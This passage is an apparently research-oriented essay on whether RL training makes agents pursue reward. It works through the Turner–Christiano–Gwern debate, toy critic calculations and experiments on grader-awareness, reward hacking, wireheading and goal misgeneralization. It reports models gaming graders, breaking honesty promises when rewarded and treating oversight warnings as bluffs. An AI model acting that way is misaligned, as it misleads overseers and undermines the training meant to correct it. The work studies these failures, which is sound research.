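The word "reward" can also refer to two different targets here. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* distinguishes an AI that maximises something like its original reward function from one that maximises the number it receives from its reward module. If y earns a reward of 10 because it delivers a parcel, the first kind of AI keeps delivering parcels, while the second would count a 10 that it wrote into its own records as just as good. The commenter reads Turner as mainly denying that training produces the second kind, and agrees with him. The commenter also finds Turner's scepticism about the first kind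 plausible, but is less sure about it.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that gradient descent selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that policy.

This objection applies even to ordinary training, where, as Christiano pointed out, reward and task completion differ unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward signal. Another participant gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. If such small gaps are everywhere, training can favour the policy that exploits them without the agent exploring anything unusual.

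Suppose an agent chooses between two strategies, each with its own softmax score. The first completes the task, and the second does whatever the grader rewards. They act the same way in 98 percent of episodes, and in the other 2 percent only the second gets the reward, so their average rewards are 0.98 and 1.00. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the second strategy needs about 3,300 updates to rise from a probability of 0.1 to one half. Starting from 0.001, it needs about 250,000. Christiano is right about which way training pushes the agent, but under a policy gradient the strength of that push depends on how often the agent already follows the strategy, which was Turner's point about the robot.

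Christiano answered that language models come to use the meanings of words, although they start as random networks that don't, so gradient descent can evidently build a way of thinking that wasn't there before. Turner replied that supervised learning supplies an exact gradient toward the right output, which reinforcement learning does not. He also thought that some features are more useful than others for choosing an action. A network that learns to get through mazes has to tell walls from exits, because the right move depends on them, but it doesn't have to represent where the reward is stored in a computer's memory.

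That reply is convincing for mazes in which reaching the exit is always rewarded. It is weaker when a fallible grader assigns the reward, because the best-rewarded action then depends on what the grader checks, and a network that represents the grader can choose actions that earn more reward than those chosen by a network that doesn't.

### What a DQN agent learns from

In another reply, which concerns critics directly, Turner said that Christiano's description of gradient descent fits a plain policy gradient but not DQN. DQN training reduces the gap between the network's estimates and its targets rather than following the gradient of expected return. The targets are partly built from the network's own estimates, and the replay buffer changes with the agent's behaviour. Turner saw little reason to expect such a process to end at the policy with the most reward. He added that a DQN agent doesn't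 learn from experiences it hasn't had.

This is true of the training data, since every row in the buffer records something that happened. But the target computed from a row can include rewards from outside that row. Q-learning's target for the step from A to C on the untried route includes the reward for y, so the agent comes to prefer that route without having taken it.

Turner's remark holds better for an untried action in a table, because no update changes the entry for z, although disappointing results from the other actions can still lead a greedy agent to choose it. The remark is least informative for a critic that generalises, since the straight-line critic came to favour z from real experiences of only x and y.

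Turner's remark therefore describes a limit on the agent's data, not on what it can come to prefer. His main concern was reward tampering, where an agent takes control of its own reward. If no recorded step resembles tampering, the critic has no basis for favouring it, just as it had none for favouring D. But if the critic's features represent tampering as similar to rewarded actions, the critic can give it a high value before the agent has tried it.

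### Rewards the agent avoids

Turner also argued that an agent might deliberately avoid a larger reward. An agent that has learned to pursue one thing may foresee that trying something more rewarding would cause training to change its aims. If it wants to keep those aims, it will avoid the experience. The experience then never enters its data, so training never pushes it toward the larger reward.

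One participant found this combination of abilities strange, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and a model-based agent would then pursue it. He thought EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would do this. The reply was that planning agents usually judge imagined futures by learned values, so an agent whose learned values favour the familiar reward may pass over the larger one even if it foresees it.

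Turner's argument also requires the agent to control its own exploration. In DQN, the random actions come from code outside the network, so the agent could influence them only indirectly, by avoiding states where one random step would reach the larger reward.

### Gwern's case for reward as the target

Gwern Branwen thinks that limiting the claim to model-free policy gradients leaves out the systems that matter. He argues that a program that plans does pursue reward. With enough simulations, AlphaZero's search would reach the actual ends of games, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. He sees the network as a cache that speeds up the search without changing what the search computes.

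He points to how such programs play. Their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. They are known for giving up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and they take big risks when they are behind. A program that had come to value captured pieces, which usually accompany winning, wouldn't play like this.

Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching for reward directly. He has said from the start that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable model of its environment. But he doesn't count AlphaZero as such a system, because its search relies heavily on learned estimates of positions. He thinks the program pursues whatever those estimates have come to track, which could be winning, capturing pieces or something odder.

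Gwern describes AlphaZero as if it searched far more than it does, while Turner describes it as it normally runs. With 800 simulations per move, most lines it searches in the middle of a game end at an estimate, but many reach a real result near the end. The style of play Gwern describes suggests that the estimates track winning quite closely, at least in games with a clear outcome and a huge amount of self-play.

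More search would still not make AlphaZero pursue the number it receives, because it searches with the rules of the game, and no legal chess move edits a score file. In the commenter's terms, more simulations make it better at maximising the reward function but give it no way to tamper with the reward module. A program like MuZero, which learns its model, could plan to tamper only if the model came to include tampering and predicted that it would increase reward.

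Gwern argues that model-free methods can train a network that optimises reward by itself, as with the recurrent network that kept adapting to a changing bandit after its weights were frozen. He also imagines a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. A fully trained agent would learn to press the button and nothing else about the game. Turner doubts that results about fully trained agents apply to real systems, because developers stop training large models long before they converge. He cares about which computations a given starting network is likely to develop. Gwern grants that most large systems won't converge, but thinks that smaller models distilled from them for a single job might.

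Language models complicate Turner's restriction further. Gwern regards them as model-based no matter which algorithm trains them, because they learn by imitating text written by people who plan.

### What the critic's features leave open

Turner and Gwern both appeal to learned values, which predict return from features of the situation. If several features always occur with reward, the data can't show which of them the value should depend on. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

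Suppose a linear critic uses three features to describe where an action leads: the task gets done, the grader approves, and the reward signal is switched on. In training, either all three are present and the return is 10, or all are absent and the return is 0. The critic fits these data whenever its three weights add up to 10. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each feature a weight of about 3.33.

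The critic can then assign values to outcomes that are not in its data. Finished work that the grader rejects has only the first feature, so it gets 3.33. Unfinished work that fools the grader has the other two, so it gets 6.67. The critic therefore gives fooling the grader a higher value than doing the task, although nothing in its data supports that ranking.

The preference reverses if the critic's input represents the task more strongly. Suppose the first feature has a value of 3 when present and the others still have a value of 1. Gradient descent again fits the data exactly, but the critic now assigns 8.18 to finished work that the grader rejects and 1.82 to unfinished work that the grader approves. This is one way to state Turner's point about the robot, whose network represented rubbish in detail and the button hardly at all.

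More data can settle which feature gets the credit. Suppose the grader makes mistakes in training, so the agent sometimes gets 0 for finished work and 10 for unfinished work. With equal features, the critic's weight on the task falls to 0, and approval and signal get 5 each. This is Christiano's objection applied to a critic instead of a policy. Separating approval from the signal requires cases in which the grader approves but no reward arrives, for instance because of a logging fault. The weight on approval then also falls to 0, and the signal gets the full 10.

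| Critic | Task done, grader rejects it | Task not done, grader approves | Signal switched on directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal features | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Task represented three times as strongly | 8.18 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Equal features, grader mistakes in the data | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Grader mistakes and logging faults in the data | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The critic's target contains the reward that arrived, not the reward the developer intended, so every case in the data where the two differ moves value towards the reward signal. A critic will come to favour the signal itself if its input represents the signal and its data include cases where the signal and the developer's approval differ. Without such cases, it will do so only if it represents the signal more strongly than the alternatives, or if the signal has some other advantage over them.

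Training on many tasks might be such an advantage, as Turner suggested in his essay, because thoughts about reward could be reinforced on every task, while skills specific to one task are reinforced only there. Suppose there are nine tasks, each with its own feature for success, and one feature for reward that all nine share. Gradient descent from zero then gives the shared feature a weight of 9 and each task's own feature a weight of 1. But successful episodes on different tasks can have more in common than reward. If the critic also has a feature for having done what the user asked, that feature and the reward feature get 4.74 each. Training on many tasks therefore favours shared features over task-specific ones, but it doesn't favour reward over other shared features.

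A plain policy gradient leaves the same ambiguity, because reinforcement strengthens all the policy's features that were active. Training an actor with a critic adds a further ambiguity, because the actor receives only a number for each action. Even if the critic's values depend entirely on the reward signal, the actor may learn only a habit of taking the actions that scored well.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines a setup that deliberately separates reward from task performance. Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing the task. A language model writes an answer and grades it between 0 and 1, then receives the grade as its reward. A model that honestly grades its answer 0.6 gets 0.6, while one that writes nonsense and grades it 1 gets 1. Giving the top grade therefore always earns more reward than honestly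 grading imperfect work, and the paper reports that grades did inflate.

The model can easily write a high grade by chance, so training can find this behaviour without a critic. The model also doesn't need to understand reward, because a habit of writing "1" in the grade field is enough. Grade inflation confirms that training follows the reward the model receives, but we can't tell from it whether the model wants reward or has only picked up the habit.

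### What pretraining changes

In 2022, Turner argued that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew anything about reward, much as people care about friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. Its values would already have formed by the time it could think about reward. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models. They are trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts about reward from the first episode, and training can reinforce those thoughts.

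The input to the critic with three features may therefore represent approval and reward strongly from the start. With a policy gradient, a reward-directed strategy may start at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, which cut the number of updates by a factor of about 76 in the earlier calculation.

In a later essay on reward hacking, Turner gave two further reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he once did. Models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs try to get reward, and may behave accordingly. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately train a model to put reward first. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't turn a model into a reward optimiser.

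The same essay divides what people call reward hacking into two behaviours. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly all the hacking seen so far is specification gaming. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a Claude model could modify its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

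This division helps, but it leaves out a case in between. A model that hard-codes test results may be doing so out of habit, or it may have worked out what the grader checks and aimed at that. In the second case, the model pursues approval without touching the reward signal. Under Turner's 2022 definition, it would be a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred reward to the finished task. Under the stricter test in his newer prediction, the model must also try to influence the signal, by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

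### Models that reason about their graders

Most of the recent evidence concerns this intermediate case. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of part of the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model o3. This part was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. The study uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its answer.

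Metagaming increased during this training on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. A narrower behaviour, in which the model says it is probably in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, since in one environment where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader in its environment.

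Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over the same period, so rewarded cheating probably isn't why the reasoning spread. It may have spread because working out what a grader checks also helps a model do the task properly. In that case, the data can't separate seeking approval from doing the task.

What a model writes about reward is weak evidence of its motives. Turner notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward" may loosely mean doing well, may be repeating text about AI, or may be pursuing reward as a step toward some other goal. OpenAI likewise found that it could not tell directly from the model's reasoning why it took misaligned actions.

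Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If f is the behaviour and R the rate at which a copy shows it, the measure of reward-seeking is

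$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). Setting the grader against another authority is essential. In earlier trials with documents about only one authority, models assumed that the others would agree with it, so a model that wanted to please users also changed its behaviour when it learned what the grader liked. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it identified the right one each time.

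They then gave checkpoints from the o3 run a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9 percent of the time if they had said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The models also followed the grader's supposed preferences on trivial points of coding style, and on average across 14 coding tests they did so more as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between other authorities.

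This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks earns approval. However, the trend was weaker on some tests than others, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The method also doesn't separate approval from the reward signal, because the late checkpoint did what it thought the grader would reward but had no chance to switch the signal on directly. In the critic with three features, the experiment would separate the first feature from the other two, but not those two from each other.

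Anthropic's models give some indication that this isn't peculiar to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Monitoring the model's internal activity revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and when the experimenters suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. If representing the grader helps the model earn reward, training should tend to strengthen that representation, contrary to what Turner expected of the maze agent.

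*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* simplifies the conflict further. The user asks for an odd or an even number, while a block of data in the prompt hints that the opposite will be rewarded. A late checkpoint from the o3 run followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. It also followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply following any hint it saw. It could also work out hints written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It still sometimes used the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

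However, the hint is only text, and obeying it earned no reward. The model may have treated the hint as a better sign of what someone really wanted than the instruction was.

Researchers also disagree about why a model behaves this way. It may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't reveal itself by acting on such an obvious hint. A researcher replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had no reason to think that taking the reward would have any bad consequences for it, and concluded that nobody can yet tell which kind of model this was.

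*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* doubts that there is a goal at all. To its author, Claude Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge, because it hardly ever acts on observations that would matter if it were trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. One of the researchers behind the document experiments replied by pointing to their results, and a fixed urge to complete tasks would indeed not produce 87 percent after one set of documents and 9 percent after another. But the urge could be to do whatever seems to be rewarded, which would also show up as reward-seeking in the experiments.

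### When a critic is not needed

Turner and those who disagreed with him asked how training could reach thoughts about reward that the agent didn't already have. A critic that generalises is one possible answer, but language models already have such thoughts, so a critic isn't needed to explain how training reaches them. Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints related to o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. If a behaviour occurs in 30 percent of answers, a group of eight contains at least one example about 94 percent of the time. GRPO can then reinforce it without a critic, if the answers containing it score better than the rest. Ordinary training tasks presumably bring it out less often, but even at 1 percent it would appear in about 8 percent of such groups.

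A model that often reasons about graders may never have tried a particular exploit, such as editing a certain grading file. A critic could favour that exploit before the model tries it if the critic had learned to assign high value to approval in general. But a policy could also favour it if its features link the file to exploits that have worked before.

A critic can also speed up the spread of reasoning that already occurs. If answers that include reasoning about what the grader checks have tended to succeed, the critic's estimate may rise when such reasoning appears. With λ below 1, that reasoning can then gain credit even in an answer that fails, as the promising step did in the earlier example.

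## How to test a training setup

Knowing the update rule, the critic's target and λ narrows down what a training setup can favour. In a large network, though, nobody can work out on paper which actions the weights treat as alike, so a developer has to measure it. Training can favour an untried action by accident, so the measurement must show whether the action's reward is the reason.

### Two environments that differ in one payoff

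Suppose z pays 100 in one copy of the three-state environment and −100 in the other, and the copies are otherwise identical. The test has four steps:

1. Keep z out of all data, including random exploration, demonstrations and stored experience.
2. Train the same setup in both copies, with the same starting weights and random numbers.
3. At regular intervals, record the policy's probability of z at C and z's rank among the critic's estimates, without executing z.
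4. Compare the copies, using only measurements from before z first enters the data.

If the results are equal across the copies, the preference for z carries no information about z's reward, even if z's probability rises to 0.9. This follows from the earlier argument about environments with the same record. A developer who trained only in the first copy could easily mistake the rise for a sign that the agent had predicted z's reward.

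The simplest way to keep the agent from taking z is to make the policy draw again whenever it draws z. The algorithm must then learn from the action the agent executed, or the record would list rewards for x and y under z. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments for testing safety, when one environment overrode the agent's moves. They had to change their code so that the learner updated on the executed move instead of the chosen one.

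A critic that learns only state values doesn't estimate the value of z directly. The developer can instead run the critic on the state that z leads to, as long as the training data doesn't include that state. This is easy with a language model, because the next state is the current text with z added.

### Adding a meter

So far, every setup should give equal results, so the comparison mainly checks that the data are clean. To find out whether a setup can use information about reward, the developer has to supply some. Suppose a meter beside each action shows its payoff, which is 0 for x, 10 for y, and 100 or −100 for z. Let the critic be linear in the reading m:

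$$\hat{Q}(C,a) = w_0 + w_1\,m(a)$$

The recorded rewards for x and y give w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1. The critic's value for z is therefore 100 in the first copy and −100 in the second. Both values are correct, even though the agent has not yet tried z. The Q-learning target for going right at A becomes 90 in the first copy and stays at 9 in the second, where y is still the best action.

A policy gradient can do the same without a critic if the policy also sees the meter. Let each action's score be θm(a), with θ starting at 0, so that each action has a probability of one third. Suppose the update considers only the permitted actions x and y, whose average reading is 5, and uses their average reward of 5 as the baseline. One trial of y then gives

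$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(10-5)(10-5) = 25\alpha$$

One trial of x also gives 25α, because both brackets are then −5. With a step size of 0.001, θ rises to 0.025, and z's score becomes 2.5 or −2.5.

| Setup | Measure for z | z pays 100 | z pays −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with separate entries starting at 0 | Value | 0 | 0 |
| Critic linear in the reading | Value | 100 | −100 |
| Policy gradient with separate scores | Probability | 0.33 | 0.33 |
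| Policy gradient with scores based on the reading | Probability | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The policy has generalised from the rewarded action to one with a similar but stronger feature, as policies with shared weights can. So the test needs a policy-gradient arm with the same inputs as the critic. If both arms prefer z where the meter reads 100, the developer can't attribute the preference to the critic. If the critic did contribute, the difference between the two copies would be larger or appear earlier than in the policy-gradient arm.

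Until they try z, both learners judge it by the meter reading, regardless of its actual reward. If the meter is broken and reads 100 when z's reward is −100, they will prefer z until they try it. Another pair of runs, with the readings swapped but the rewards unchanged, confirms this.

The cue also has to vary during training, or the agent can't learn what it means. Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) and A2C (an on-policy actor-critic method), to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one cell. The agents could see the lava, but its position had never changed in training, and in the new layout they sometimes ran straight into it. Their average returns there were −72.5 and −78.5, although the reward for reaching the goal was 50.

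### A high reading with the task undone

In the example so far, an agent that prefers z might be pursuing the reward or whatever task the reward stands for. To distinguish these, suppose y completes the task, x and z do not, and z gives a meter reading of 100. The critic's inputs are now the meter reading and a feature that equals 1 if the task is done.

As with the three-feature critic in the previous section, the credit each feature gets depends on how strongly the input represents it. Gradient descent from zero, with no constant term, gives the reading a weight of 0.990 and the task 0.099, so the critic values z at 99 and y at 10. If the meter displays the same payoffs in hundreds, so that y reads 0.1 and z reads 1, the weights become 0.990 and 9.90. The value of z then falls to 0.99 while y stays at 10, so changing the meter's units alone reverses the ranking.

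The test should include runs with and without a few recorded actions that read 0.1, leave the task undone and still receive a reward of 10, because a single such action would bring z's value back to 100.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with PPO in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. In CoinRun, the coin game from the previous section, the coin gives a reward of 10 and is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The coin was in plain view, but training had not made the agent favour collecting it in the middle of a level, a rewarded behaviour it had never practised.

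Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also measured the critic separately from the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases. An actor trained with a critic may therefore not seek the states the critic rates highest, which is a good reason to record both z's probability and its rank.

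Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments show how arbitrary the learned goal can be. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simplified five-by-five maze, but noted that even a random agent there usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. A test therefore needs a chance baseline. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

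In another maze, keys open chests, and only opening a chest brings reward. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts such levels by whether they distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do, while most with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly do. A developer could control the share of distinguishing levels to see how much of this evidence a setup needs.

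All these agents had critics. Langosco and colleagues didn't train a policy-gradient agent without one for comparison, or vary the payoff of a withheld action, so their results can't show what the critic contributed.

### What can look like foresight

Exploration may leak the withheld action into the data. Without a meter, runs that use the same random numbers should match exactly, so any difference between them is a sign of a leak. (On hardware that rounds differently from run to run, the developer has to compare averages over many runs.) With a meter, the runs differ anyway, so only a log of executed actions will reveal the leak. Experience can matter even without reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels, with no reward information there, generalised to the intended goal.

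Exploration limits what we can conclude from the gridworld results. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al.) gives each environment a hidden performance score alongside the visible reward. In one environment, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and stepping into a bucket makes them all look watered. In another, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a track and can collect it by moving back and forth over one arrow. Both Rainbow and A2C learned to exploit the visible reward and did poorly on the hidden score.

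But Rainbow began with entirely random moves, and its exploration rate fell to 1 percent over the first 900,000 of its million steps. It made about 455,000 random moves on grids of at most ten by ten cells, so it will have entered the bucket many times before settling there. The researchers also trained with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A paired test should keep every run, because the critic's failures are part of the result.

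An environment in "AI Safety Gridworlds" isolates the effect of the critic's target. Drinking a flask of whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky when trained on the Q-learning target and to avoid it when trained on Sarsa's. Q-learning's max operator values the whisky as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, which it can't reliably do when drunk. The agent had already tried the whisky during training, so this is evidence that training can overvalue what follows an action, not that it can favour an action the agent has never taken.

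Knowledge from pretraining can also make an agent favour z. In that case, the preference is present before the first update and follows the action's name when the developer swaps names. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models with no training in those environments. They included only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves in the prompts, to limit what the models could recognise. GPT-5-mini still averaged 13.26 in visible reward on the tomato task and 3.41 on the hidden measure.

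A model can read meaning into even a single-letter label. In an environment with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, apparently by accepting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile marked "I" for an item to collect.

An agent may also leave a task undone because it doesn't know what the task is. When Çağatan and Zhao told the instruction-tuned version of the same model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. This widened the gap between visible and hidden reward because, before finding safer strategies, the models settled on ones they could already carry out. We would expect this if training mostly reinforced sampled behaviour.

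Overestimation gives z a high rank in both copies, including the one where its meter reads −100. Chance errors vary with the random seed. A critic that ranked three actions at random would put z last in the −100 copy and first in the other in one pair of runs out of nine, and would do so in five pairs out of five only once in 59,049 tries. Agreement between seeds does not prove foresight, however. The straight-line critic from earlier valued z at 20 every time because of how it coded the actions. The evidence needed is a difference between the copies that follows the cue.

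### Cues to reward in trained language models

The document experiments by Højmark and colleagues come closest to the paired test. Their synthetic documents serve as the meter, and the two copies of the model receive opposite readings. They tested the o3 checkpoints and two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. On one coding-style choice, the exploit-trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the exploit-trained version and 2 in the original.

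A single copy would have been misleading because both sets of documents reduced the early o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking below its original rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The researchers also kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, since a model might simply imitate them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that they kept the cue out of the prompt because a model may be suspicious of it there. For example, one model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. A developer who uses a cue in the prompt should therefore check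 that the model believes it.

The document experiments don't show whether training raises the probability of an untried action, because the researchers added the documents after the reinforcement learning, when the models were already breaking promises.

### What a full comparison would need

None of these experiments does all three things the full comparison requires: withhold a rewarded action from all data, vary only that action's payoff, and compare a learner that has a critic with a policy-gradient learner given the same inputs.

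The tomato environment would need few changes. The experimenter could block the bucket during training and build two copies of the environment, one in which the bucket makes every tomato look watered and one in which it makes them all look dry. A meter would show the visible reward available on each tile. The experimenter could then train agents with Rainbow, A2C and REINFORCE, using the same network and inputs, and compare their preferences for stepping into the bucket while it is still blocked.

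For a language model, the withheld action could be an exploit such as editing a grading file. The developer would discard every answer containing the exploit before computing an update, then compare GRPO with PPO at λ = 1 and at a lower λ. Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take impractically many samples, but the developer can write out an example of the exploit and compute the probability the model assigns to it. The test's main weakness is that the filter may miss a differently worded version of the exploit.

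The exploit must also be one the model doesn't already attempt often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Such models would suit the test if the developer leaves that instruction out.
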